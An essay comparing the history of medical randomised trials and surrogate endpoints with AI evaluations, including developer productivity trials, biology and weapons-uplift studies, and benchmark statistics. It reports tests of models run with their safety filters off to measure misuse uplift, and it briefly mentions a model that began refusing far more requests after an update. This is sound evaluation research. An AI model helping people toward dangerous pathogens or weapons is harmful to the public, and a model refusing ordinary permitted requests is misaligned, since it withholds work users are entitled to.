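In the 1990s many cancer specialists believed that very high doses of chemotherapy could control advanced breast cancer. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors first collected some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells and returned them after the chemotherapy. Tumours often shrank dramatically in small studies without a control group.

By the end of the decade, more than 20,000 American women had undergone the treatment, according to *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (Mayer, 2005). Mayer, a patient advocate, had a friend whose insurer refused to pay for a second transplant because it was experimental. The friend went to court, and the judge, himself a cancer survivor, ruled for her. She died six months later from damage to her bone marrow. Some lawmakers made insurers pay for the treatment, newspapers ran stories about dying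 young mothers, and hospitals had transplant beds to fill. Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a new drug works, but doctors may use drugs already on sale at whatever doses they choose, so no regulator could insist on a trial.

Early access of this kind makes it hard to recruit a control group. A woman who could get a transplant from her own doctor had little reason to join a trial that gave her a 50% chance of not getting one. Mayer believes this added years to the trials. If one in twenty of the women treated had joined a trial instead, that would have added 1,000 patients.

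Patients who do enrol may not stay in their assigned group. Suppose a treatment cuts deaths from 40% to 30%. If three in ten control patients get it elsewhere, the control group's death rate falls to 37%. The trial then has to detect a difference of 7 points instead of 10, which takes about twice as many patients. Meanwhile, the only available results come from uncontrolled studies, which overstate the treatment's benefit because hospitals offer it to women strong enough to survive it. These results increase demand for the treatment, which makes enrolment even harder. AI researchers now face a similar problem when programmers refuse to work without AI.

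In 1999 several randomised trials reported, and most found that the transplants did not help women live longer. The striking exception came from Werner Bezwoda in South Africa. Other researchers visited to check his records and found that he had falsified his results, which randomisation cannot prevent. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* judges that fraudulent South African trials had been crucial in promoting the treatment.

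All the main advocacy groups except the National Breast Cancer Coalition had pressed for access to the unproven treatment. Many people thought the coalition uncaring for refusing to campaign for it. Mayer came to think that the advocates who won broad access had delayed finding out whether the treatment worked, and that an earlier answer would have saved many of the women they meant to help.

### Where the resisters had a point

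Some treatments work so well that a randomised trial adds little. On 25 May 1940 Howard Florey's team in Oxford injected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the others were alive. If penicillin had done nothing and four of the eight mice were going to die anyway, the chance that those four would be exactly the untreated ones was 1 in 70. The results were just as clear in patients who would almost certainly have died without the drug. Doctors who demanded a control group in such cases would have let people die to confirm what was already clear. But antibiotics also led doctors to expect obvious effects from every good drug, and few later treatments have worked that well.

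AIDS activists had a strong case too. A trial that takes three years is useless to a patient with no other treatment and perhaps a year to live. Under pressure from activists, the FDA had by 1993 introduced rules that allowed drugs for life-threatening illnesses onto the market on early evidence, as long as the company later confirmed the benefit in a randomised trial. This was a reasonable compromise, but companies struggled to recruit patients for the later trials once anyone could get the drug. In 2003 an FDA committee reviewed seven cancer drugs whose makers had not completed these trials.

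Gefitinib, one of the drugs approved under these rules, supports the objection that patients differ. It shrank tumours in about 10% of patients with advanced lung cancer, and researchers found a mutation in most of those patients' tumours. A large trial later found no overall benefit, because its result averaged the patients the drug helped with those it didn't. But doctors could not have identified the patients it helped from clinical experience, and finding them took laboratory work.

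Surgeons had additional reasons to resist trials. The result of an operation depends on who performs it, and surgeons get better with practice. A good operation may therefore do badly in an early trial because surgeons are still learning it, but if they delay the trial, they may no longer want to offer anything else. Patients also know whether they have had an operation unless the control group has sham surgery, which raises ethical problems.

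Finally, doctors who felt uneasy about experimenting on patients were often right about how trials treated them. Equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better, may justify assigning treatments at random, but not without telling the patient. Meinert quotes one of the doctors from the 1948 streptomycin trial, who recalled that neither group of patients knew they were in a trial. The tolbutamide trial started without consent forms, and its organisers avoided the word "trial" because they thought it would alarm people. The US Public Health Service did not require the researchers it funded to document patients' consent until 1966.

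Silverman replied to the ethical critics that ordinary practice was no safer. Doctors who tried a new treatment on every patient could call it a modification of existing practice and avoid consent rules and review, while those who gave it to a random half of their patients faced every restriction on experiments. Yet treating every patient exposed more people to the risk and taught doctors less.

### ISIS-2

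The complaint that trials were slow and costly was true of the diabetes study, which followed its patients until 1975. In the 1980s a group at Oxford showed that trials didn't have to be slow or costly. They wanted to test two cheap treatments for the clot that causes most heart attacks: an infusion of streptokinase, which dissolves the clot, and aspirin, which keeps it from growing.

Many cardiologists were hostile to the trial of streptokinase and aspirin. Streptokinase caused bleeding in the brain in about one patient in a thousand. A doctor would remember a death from this bleeding, but could not tell which patients the drug had saved. One expert refused to randomise his patients because he was certain that aspirin would do nothing and that streptokinase was dangerous. *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference* (Smith, Elwood and colleagues, 2014) reports this account from a talk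 by the medical historian Conrad Keating.

Existing trials of streptokinase had each been too small to show an effect. When the Oxford group combined their results, deaths were about 20% lower with the drug. The group needed thousands of patients to find out whether this was real, so it made its trial, ISIS-2, very easy to join. Doctors enrolled patients by phone and filled in little paperwork. Each patient received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, so one trial could test both drugs. Placebos kept doctors from knowing which treatment a patient had received. More than 17,000 people took part at 417 hospitals in 16 countries. The trial took three years and cost £2 million, or less than £120 a patient. A maker of streptokinase paid for it.

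Large trials mattered because differences due to chance grow more slowly than the number of deaths. If a drug does nothing, the number of deaths in two equal groups will still typically differ by about the square root of the total. With 10 deaths against 8, chance typically produces a gap of about 4, so a gap of 2 is no evidence that the drug works. With 100 against 80, chance produces a gap of about 13, so the actual gap of 20 is suggestive but unconvincing. In ISIS-2, there were roughly 1,000 deaths without streptokinase and 800 with it, a gap nearly five times the 42 or so expected from chance.

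Each drug cut deaths by roughly a fifth, and the two together by about 40%. In a 1987 survey, before the full results appeared, 2% of cardiologists routinely used clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. By 1989, 68% did. The expert who had refused to take part adopted both drugs and admitted his mistake. Few trials have changed practice so quickly, though some of the credit belongs to GISSI, an Italian trial that had reported a benefit from streptokinase shortly before.

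ISIS-2 differed from the tolbutamide trial in more than size. Its results were good news for doctors, who gained a new treatment, and for a company that stood to profit from it. The tolbutamide trial indicated that diabetes specialists had been prescribing a useless and possibly harmful drug, and it threatened the manufacturer's sales. The question in ISIS-2 was also easier to answer, since many deaths from a heart attack come within weeks, while the complications of diabetes take years to develop.

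### Who made trials normal?

Public money paid for most of the early trials, because companies had little reason to test drugs that already sold well. The US government funded the diabetes trial and convened the meeting that led to the oxygen trial. In Britain, the Medical Research Council kept a permanent Statistical Research Unit under Bradford Hill. Hill's colleague Richard Doll later moved to Oxford, where he and Richard Peto built up the group that ran ISIS-2. Because of these groups, a doctor who wanted to run a trial could find people who had done it before.

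But statisticians could not persuade cardiologists by themselves. Keating credits much of the recruitment to Peter Sleight, an eminent cardiologist whom his peers trusted. *The Lancet* printed the names of all the collaborators, so hundreds of hospitals had a share in the result before anyone asked them to act on it. In the diabetes trial, by contrast, years of hostile headlines in medical newspapers helped turn doctors against the result.

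The law forced drug companies to run trials, but it also delayed the tolbutamide warning, made insurers pay for transplants and encouraged doctors to restrict oxygen more than the evidence justified.

Historians differ over which of these forces mattered most. Harry Marks's *The Progress of Experiment* (1997) emphasises reformers within American medicine who distrusted drug advertising and individual doctors' unaided judgement, and who found allies among statisticians. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) gives the FDA a larger part, because its officials could keep a drug off the market and so could decide what counted as proof. Bothwell and Podolsky's *The Emergence of the Randomized, Controlled Trial* (2016) describes trials as a means of "taming the therapeutic marketplace". *Assessing the Gold Standard* (2016), which they wrote with other colleagues, also stresses that economic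 and political forces shape what medical knowledge gets produced and who hears of it.

Marks's account of the reformers explains why the oxygen and diabetes trials took place, since no regulator demanded either. It doesn't explain why only one of them changed practice within a year. Carpenter's account fits new drugs best, because a company that needs permission to sell a drug will pay for a trial, and patients cannot get the drug elsewhere while it runs. With tolbutamide already on the market, the FDA took 13 years to add a warning to its label. The government acted faster on phenformin, the other tablet in the diabetes trial, taking it off general sale in 1977 because patients were dying of a recognisable side effect, a build-up of acid in the blood. Nobody had comparable power over bone marrow transplants, and thousands of women had them before the trials were finished.

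## Do AI evaluations use control groups and random assignment?

A small but growing number of AI evaluations use control groups and random assignment. Most still test a model with no people involved, but since 2025 researchers have run several randomised trials in which some participants work with AI and others work without it. The best of these have features that medical researchers didn't bring together until 1948, such as random assignment and assessors who don't know which group a result came from. They have also run into the problem that delayed the transplant trials, which is that people who can get a treatment elsewhere are reluctant to join a trial where they might go without it.

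### Programmers with and without AI

By early 2025 there seemed to be good evidence that AI made programmers faster. Models did well on coding benchmarks, and two experiments with set exercises had found time savings of 21% and 56%. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the claim on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average.

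Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. For each job, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported how long it took. Every developer did some jobs each way, so differences in skill could not distort the comparison much, as they might well have if eight developers had worked with AI and the other eight without.

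The developers also described each job before the coin flip. This mattered because earlier studies of real work had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both numbers without getting more done, for example by writing the same function at greater length.

The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The developers were in much the same position as the doctors who prescribed tolbutamide, because they could watch AI write code in seconds but couldn't see how long the same job would have taken without it.

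The developers knew when they were using AI and timed themselves, which would be a serious weakness in many drug trials. But they expected AI to speed them up, so wishful reporting would have hidden a slowdown. By chance, the jobs assigned to AI were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Jobs with AI took 34% longer in the raw figures, and the 19% estimate adjusts for the difference in difficulty. The result covers only programmers working on large projects they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025.

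METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimated that they took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated that the 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up. When METR published the figures in February 2026, it warned that they were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some jobs out of the trial for this reason.

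For example, suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 110 minutes and the other five to 30 minutes, so the average time falls from 120 minutes to 70, a saving of 42%. If the developer submits one of the five jobs that suit AI best, there is a 50% chance that the coin flip will require spending two hours on work that AI would finish in 30 minutes. The developer therefore does those five with AI, outside the trial, and submits only the others. The trial then finds that AI cuts the time from 120 minutes to 110, a saving of 8%. That is correct for the jobs in the trial, but far too low for the developer's work as a whole.

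The developers who rely on AI most are also the least willing to join, and METR made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers who joined didn't finish jobs that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned jobs were mostly long, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it is. Abandoning jobs does more damage than withholding them from the study, because it happens after the coin flip and so makes the two sets of jobs differ.

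METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the time saved, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so even the hours spent on one job had become hard to count.

None of METR's ideas for a better trial removes the problem completely. It could pay more for a shorter and stricter study. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back but make the work less realistic. Or it could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Anyone who joined would face a 50% chance of having no AI for the whole study, so the keenest AI users would stay away.

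### Novices in the laboratory

The most elaborate AI trial so far addressed a safety question. By early 2025, one OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. This raised fears that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, but nobody knew whether good answers would help a beginner do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial at Active Site, a non-profit organisation. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, with no human guidance. The models ran without the filters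 that normally block dangerous questions, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

This trial was better designed in several respects than many past medical trials. The researchers registered the main endpoint, completion of three core tasks, in advance. The people who judged whether participants had succeeded did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers gave everyone a laptop and blocked AI models on the internet group's laptops. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

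Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks. With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

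Hong and colleagues therefore looked at partial success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The researchers used a statistical model to pool all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. But the interval's upper limit may be the most useful number for someone worried about misuse, because it suggests that an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models and users.

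As the weeks passed, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would succeed, and 12% of those without it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, while the superforecasters' medians were 16% and 8%.

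These forecasts badly overestimated how many people would finish. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were only four. The two medians also imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial did not rule that out. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for beginners, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI helps.

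Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%, up from 0.3%. Recording such answers before a trial makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result the way the diabetes specialists did.

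The trial's findings already describe an older generation of models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, so lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the beginners back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. It would take another trial to find out whether more people would now succeed, since better advice may not help someone who can't carry it out.

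A study of work on computers had very different results, although it used models of about the same age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, ran the study jointly with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of the answers right, and those with AI got about 17%. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

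The study was less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten participants did most of the question sets, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it in a fixed order, like Fibiger's alternate days. Only the other 47, who did longer computing tasks, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. But a threefold gain is too large for the alternation alone to explain. The results more likely differed from Active Site's because the tasks were different. Novices can submit whatever a model writes in answer to an on-screen question, but they have to do laboratory work by hand. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Benchmarks made up of on-screen questions may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what novices can do in a laboratory, which is the outcome that matters.

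### Trials of newer models

Researchers have begun to run trials with models from 2026, and the effects are sometimes large. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent helps people rerun the computer analysis in a published paper and check that they get the same result. Five people worked on 20 papers in 50 sessions of up to three hours, half of them with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long. The true gap is probably wider, because five of the sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of those with it did.

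The five participants also co-wrote the paper, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct, so a fast wrong answer would have counted as a gain. Still, the agent did everything except two set-up steps in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. For tasks like these, the comparison is increasingly between a person and a machine, and the user's skill matters less.

Other trials have responded to widespread AI use by dropping the group without AI. For example, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google ran through its health app until May 2026, compared tools built to help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that had only minimal instructions. Medical trials also drop the untreated group once a treatment has become standard, as the Medical Research Council did in the trial that followed its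 first test of streptomycin. An AI trial with this design cannot show whether either tool is better than no AI at all.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomised whole classes because students talk to each other. The researchers did not try to keep the comparison classes free of AI, since students use chatbots on their own. They measured what an instructor's planned use of AI adds to whatever students already do. New classes joined in each of three terms up to spring 2026, so the researchers could account for growth in students' own AI use. Instructors had to choose their measures of learning before they knew which group their class was in.

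Developers also run such studies before releasing a model, though not always as full trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had 527 participants, and the experts who graded the written plans did not know who had used the model. The researchers tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, but balancing that one trait is no substitute for random assignment.

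The design also lacks a control for extra time. One group wrote plans without the model and improved them with it on a second day, but no group had a second day without it. Most people can improve a plan with another day to work on it. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a gain in a second comparison, between people who had the model from the start and people who never had it.

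### A treatment that keeps changing

An AI model can change during a trial, whereas a tablet's contents stay the same. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more requests after an update, although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the trial. If the update reaches some participants before others, or some finish before it arrives, participants in the same group have received different treatments. Zhang and colleagues added a new model halfway through their study and found no significant effect on the results, perhaps because only 11% of participants used it.

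The comparison group is just as hard to keep stable. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so researchers have to define "internet only" more specifically. Active Site blocked AI models on its laptops, Zhang and colleagues told participants how to avoid the summaries, and METR's first trial let developers use search engines as usual. The resources available to the comparison group can decide the result. In Zhang's study, AI failed to help on only one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% on those tasks, compared with 53% for people with it.

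People in the comparison group may also use AI in secret. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues expects this to happen more than in drug trials, where patients usually can't get the drug. The bone marrow transplants suggest that this understates the problem in medicine, but AI is certainly easier to get than a transplant. Cheating shrinks the measured effect, which makes a tool look less useful than it is in a productivity trial and a model look safer than it is in a misuse trial.

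A third difficulty is that users improve with practice. Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from it today and much more after six months. In Active Site's trial, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to explain it. A company choosing software may care most about the effect on its current staff, but the effect on people who have had years to learn to use a model may matter more when deciding whether to release it. A trial of beginners will probably underestimate that effect.

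The experts proposed several remedies. Developers could keep a fixed version of a model available until a study ends. Researchers could train participants beforehand, or measure their skill and balance the groups accordingly. They could also offer an amnesty at the end, so that people who had used AI against the rules could admit it without losing their pay. Companies that release a product in some regions before others could let researchers compare the regions, which would take little extra effort because the releases are already staggered.

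*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, turns much of this advice into 33 guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should fix the model version, monitor AI use in the comparison group and randomise whole teams or classes where people share what they learn. Each conclusion should name the people, the task, the AI system, the alternative it was compared with and the period studied. When the guidelines appeared, nobody had tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable.

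The guidelines also set a stricter statistical standard than most fields use. For a new claim about AI's effects, chance alone should produce a result at least as extreme less than once in 200 times, rather than the usual once in 20. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown would fall short, since its confidence interval corresponds to about 1 in 40. The study of reproducing papers would pass easily even though its participants were five of its own authors, because a strict threshold guards against chance results but doesn't correct a weak design.

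A strict threshold for statistical significance can also mislead when the effect being tested is a danger. Requiring very strong proof that a drug works protects patients from useless drugs, but requiring equally strong proof that a model helps people build weapons would let dangerous models pass as harmless whenever the trial was small. For such trials, the upper end of the confidence interval is a better guide than the threshold, and the guidelines ask researchers to report intervals.

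### Tests of a model alone

Tests that involve only models seldom need random assignment, but they do need something to compare the score with. Drug trials need two groups of patients because a doctor cannot treat the same migraine attack both with and without a tablet. A tester, however, can give the same question to two models, or to one model ten times, and no attempt affects the next if the tester clears the model's memory in between.

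One possible comparison is a human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks. On a test of practical virology, experts in Zhang's study averaged 22%, and novices with AI averaged 28%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and they might have done better with more time or a larger reward. The groups in such a comparison may differ in more than the treatment, which was also a weakness of Roux's comparison of diphtheria patients in two hospitals.

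An evaluation can also use an earlier model as the control. The comparison shows whether the new model has improved, provided that nothing else has changed. That is hard to ensure with agents, because a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes its instructions to the computer. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks with two scaffolds at the same setting, and it solved 95% of the tasks with one and 51% with the other. A company that tested its new model with the first scaffold and a rival's model with the second could report a large lead that came entirely from the scaffolds.

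Luck affects these scores too. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the run and average the results. But repeated runs can't correct for luck in the choice of questions. Suppose model A answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 83%. Another 500 questions of the same kind might have suited A better. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be

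1.96 × √( 0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500 ) = 0.048,

or about 4.8 percentage points. The gap of 3 points could therefore reflect a true difference anywhere from about −2 to 8 points, and B may not be better at all. Gavarret's stricter rule from 1840 would put the limit at 6.9 points. To bring the usual margin down to 3 points, the testers would need about 1,300 questions for each model.

They can do better with the questions they have, because both models usually answer the same ones. Some questions are easy for both models and others are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. Suppose B gets 25 questions right that A gets wrong, and A gets 10 right that B gets wrong. B is still ahead by 15 questions, or 3 points. If *b* and *c* stand for these two counts and *n* for the number of questions, the margin is now

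1.96 × √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*,

which comes to 2.3 points. The interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, so B probably is better on questions of this kind.

The gain from pairing depends on how similar the two models are. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 151 of the 500 questions, and the margin would again be 4.8 points. With 65 disagreements, the margin would be 3.1 points and the result would still fall just short of convincing. To calculate the paired margin, readers need the results for each question, not just the two published percentages.

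Many tests of agents are much smaller than this, because each task takes a long time to build and run. With 39 tasks, each success adds 2.6 percentage points to an agent's score, and the ranking of the leading agents is mostly due to luck. Among the agents tested by Nadgir and colleagues, the one that solved 95% of the tasks has a 95% interval from 83% to 99%, and the best, which solved all of them, has an interval from 91% to 100%.

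Despite these limits, developers rely on tests of models alone because they can run them in the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four leading models during that time. In an article for METR, one of the trial's organisers puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is expensive compared with ISIS-2, but one well-known biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million to build. The organiser proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks developers use in the meantime still predict what people can do. If a trial found that a model was more dangerous than its scores had suggested, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This would not work if the public had already been able to download the model, because people could keep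 using their own copies.

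## Do the measures stand for the outcomes that matter?

Benchmarks can fill the gaps between expensive trials only if better scores go with better results for the people affected. Medicine has the same problem when a trial uses a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters. A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure after two months, but counting strokes may take years and many more patients. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main endpoint range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*).

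### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors have extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled with blood. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had good reason to blame the extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart back to normal. Drug companies developed medicines that suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, expecting to prevent deaths.

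Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how regulators came to accept this endpoint. The FDA and the companies held a conference on whether the companies had to show fewer deaths or only fewer extra beats. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the panel, had the companies' support and cut off discussion when critics asked for it. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The panel chose suppression, and the FDA accepted it, although several FDA officials acknowledged that this would not guarantee any benefit to patients. Leefmann assumes Holman's history is correct without checking it independently.

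The trial that tested the theory began in 1987. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that doctors enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By the end of March 1989, one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients, for whom treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure, went on to the randomised stage, in which some received the drug that had suppressed their extra beats and others received a placebo.

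In April 1989 the organisers stopped testing encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, over an average of ten months.

Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths. It killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, new heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so doctors had little warning. As with tolbutamide, an individual death gave them no reason to suspect the drug. Researchers did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

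The FDA and the manufacturers then advised doctors to stop using both drugs for milder rhythm problems. They kept the approval for immediately life-threatening ones because the trial had not included patients with those problems. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the organisers continued the trial with moricizine and tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. According to Leefmann, the results were similarly bad.

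### Why a good predictor can be a bad endpoint

Suppose 10% of heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 2% of those without them. A badly scarred heart may cause both the extra beats and the deaths. A drug that removes the beats would then leave the scar, and 10% would still die. If the drug also harmed the heart in some other way and killed another 5%, the death rate would rise to 15%, even though every patient's heart trace had improved.

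In April 1989, the month in which the organisers stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition that would exclude such markers. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a marker counts as a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on the marker is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main criterion, in simplified form, is

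P(death | marker, treatment) = P(death | marker).

Once the doctor knows a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received must give no further information about the risk of death. Any effect of the treatment on survival must therefore show up in the marker. The marker must also predict death, and the change that the treatment produces in the marker must alter the average risk.

Extra heartbeats predicted death but did not meet the main criterion. If they had, patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed would have died less often than those on placebo, but they died more than twice as often.

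Prentice defines a surrogate with respect to a particular set of treatments, and no marker is a valid surrogate for every treatment of a disease. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

The criterion is hard to use in practice because researchers can check it only with data from a trial in which deaths have already been counted, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the treatment's effect on the marker causes its effect on survival. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criterion ignores common causes of the marker and survival, such as the scarred heart. Ignoring them can lead to the "surrogate paradox",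 in which a treatment improves a marker associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

Statisticians now prefer to look at many trials together, plotting each treatment's effect on the marker against its effect on the outcome. If the points lie close to a line, the marker has trial-level surrogacy, which means that a new treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome, provided the treatment resembles the earlier ones. Blood pressure does well on this test. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. They add that this does not validate blood pressure as a surrogate for an operation on the nerves of the kidney, which lowers blood pressure by other means.

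Many other surrogates have much weaker support. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates. At 0.7, effects on the surrogate account for about half of the variation in effects on survival. Outside cancer, researchers often have not checked how strong the link is. Emory University reports that for 22 of 37 markers that companies may use to win FDA approval of drugs for chronic diseases, nobody had published a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of several studies) of the link with any clinical outcome. Thirty-five years after the arrhythmia trial, researchers still often used surrogates without validating them, although they knew how.

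### Does a better score predict a better product?

A company that changes an AI product faces the same problem when it relies on a test score. In Schultzberg's example, a company is about to release a new version of its customer support chatbot. It first has a language model grade a sample of the chatbot's replies on whether they solve the customer's problem and follow company policy. But the company cares about whether problems stay solved, so that customers don't ask for a human or come back within seven days.

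Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which such a test can be valid. Output-level validity means the grader agrees with humans about individual replies. Cross-system validity means people prefer the chatbots that score best. Most checks of AI tests stop at one of these.

Unit-level validity applies Prentice's criterion to each customer. It requires that a change to the chatbot affect the customer's outcome only through the score. The company usually can't check this, because it grades replies to stored questions but measures outcomes in live customers. Trial-level validity treats each product change as a trial. The company checks whether earlier changes, such as new prompts or models, that raised the score more also solved more problems in A/B tests. Only this relationship can justify releasing the next change on its score alone. Schultzberg proves that this relationship can be absent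 even when Prentice's criterion holds exactly within every experiment, and perfect when the criterion fails.

Comparisons across systems can be especially misleading. Newer models tend to be more useful and to score higher on most benchmarks, so almost any benchmark will correlate with usefulness across several generations of models. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of product change. Within each kind, gains in the score are unrelated to gains in the outcome. With the two kinds combined, the squared correlation is 0.81, because one kind has larger gains on both measures. A company should therefore decide which past changes resemble the next one before calculating any correlation.

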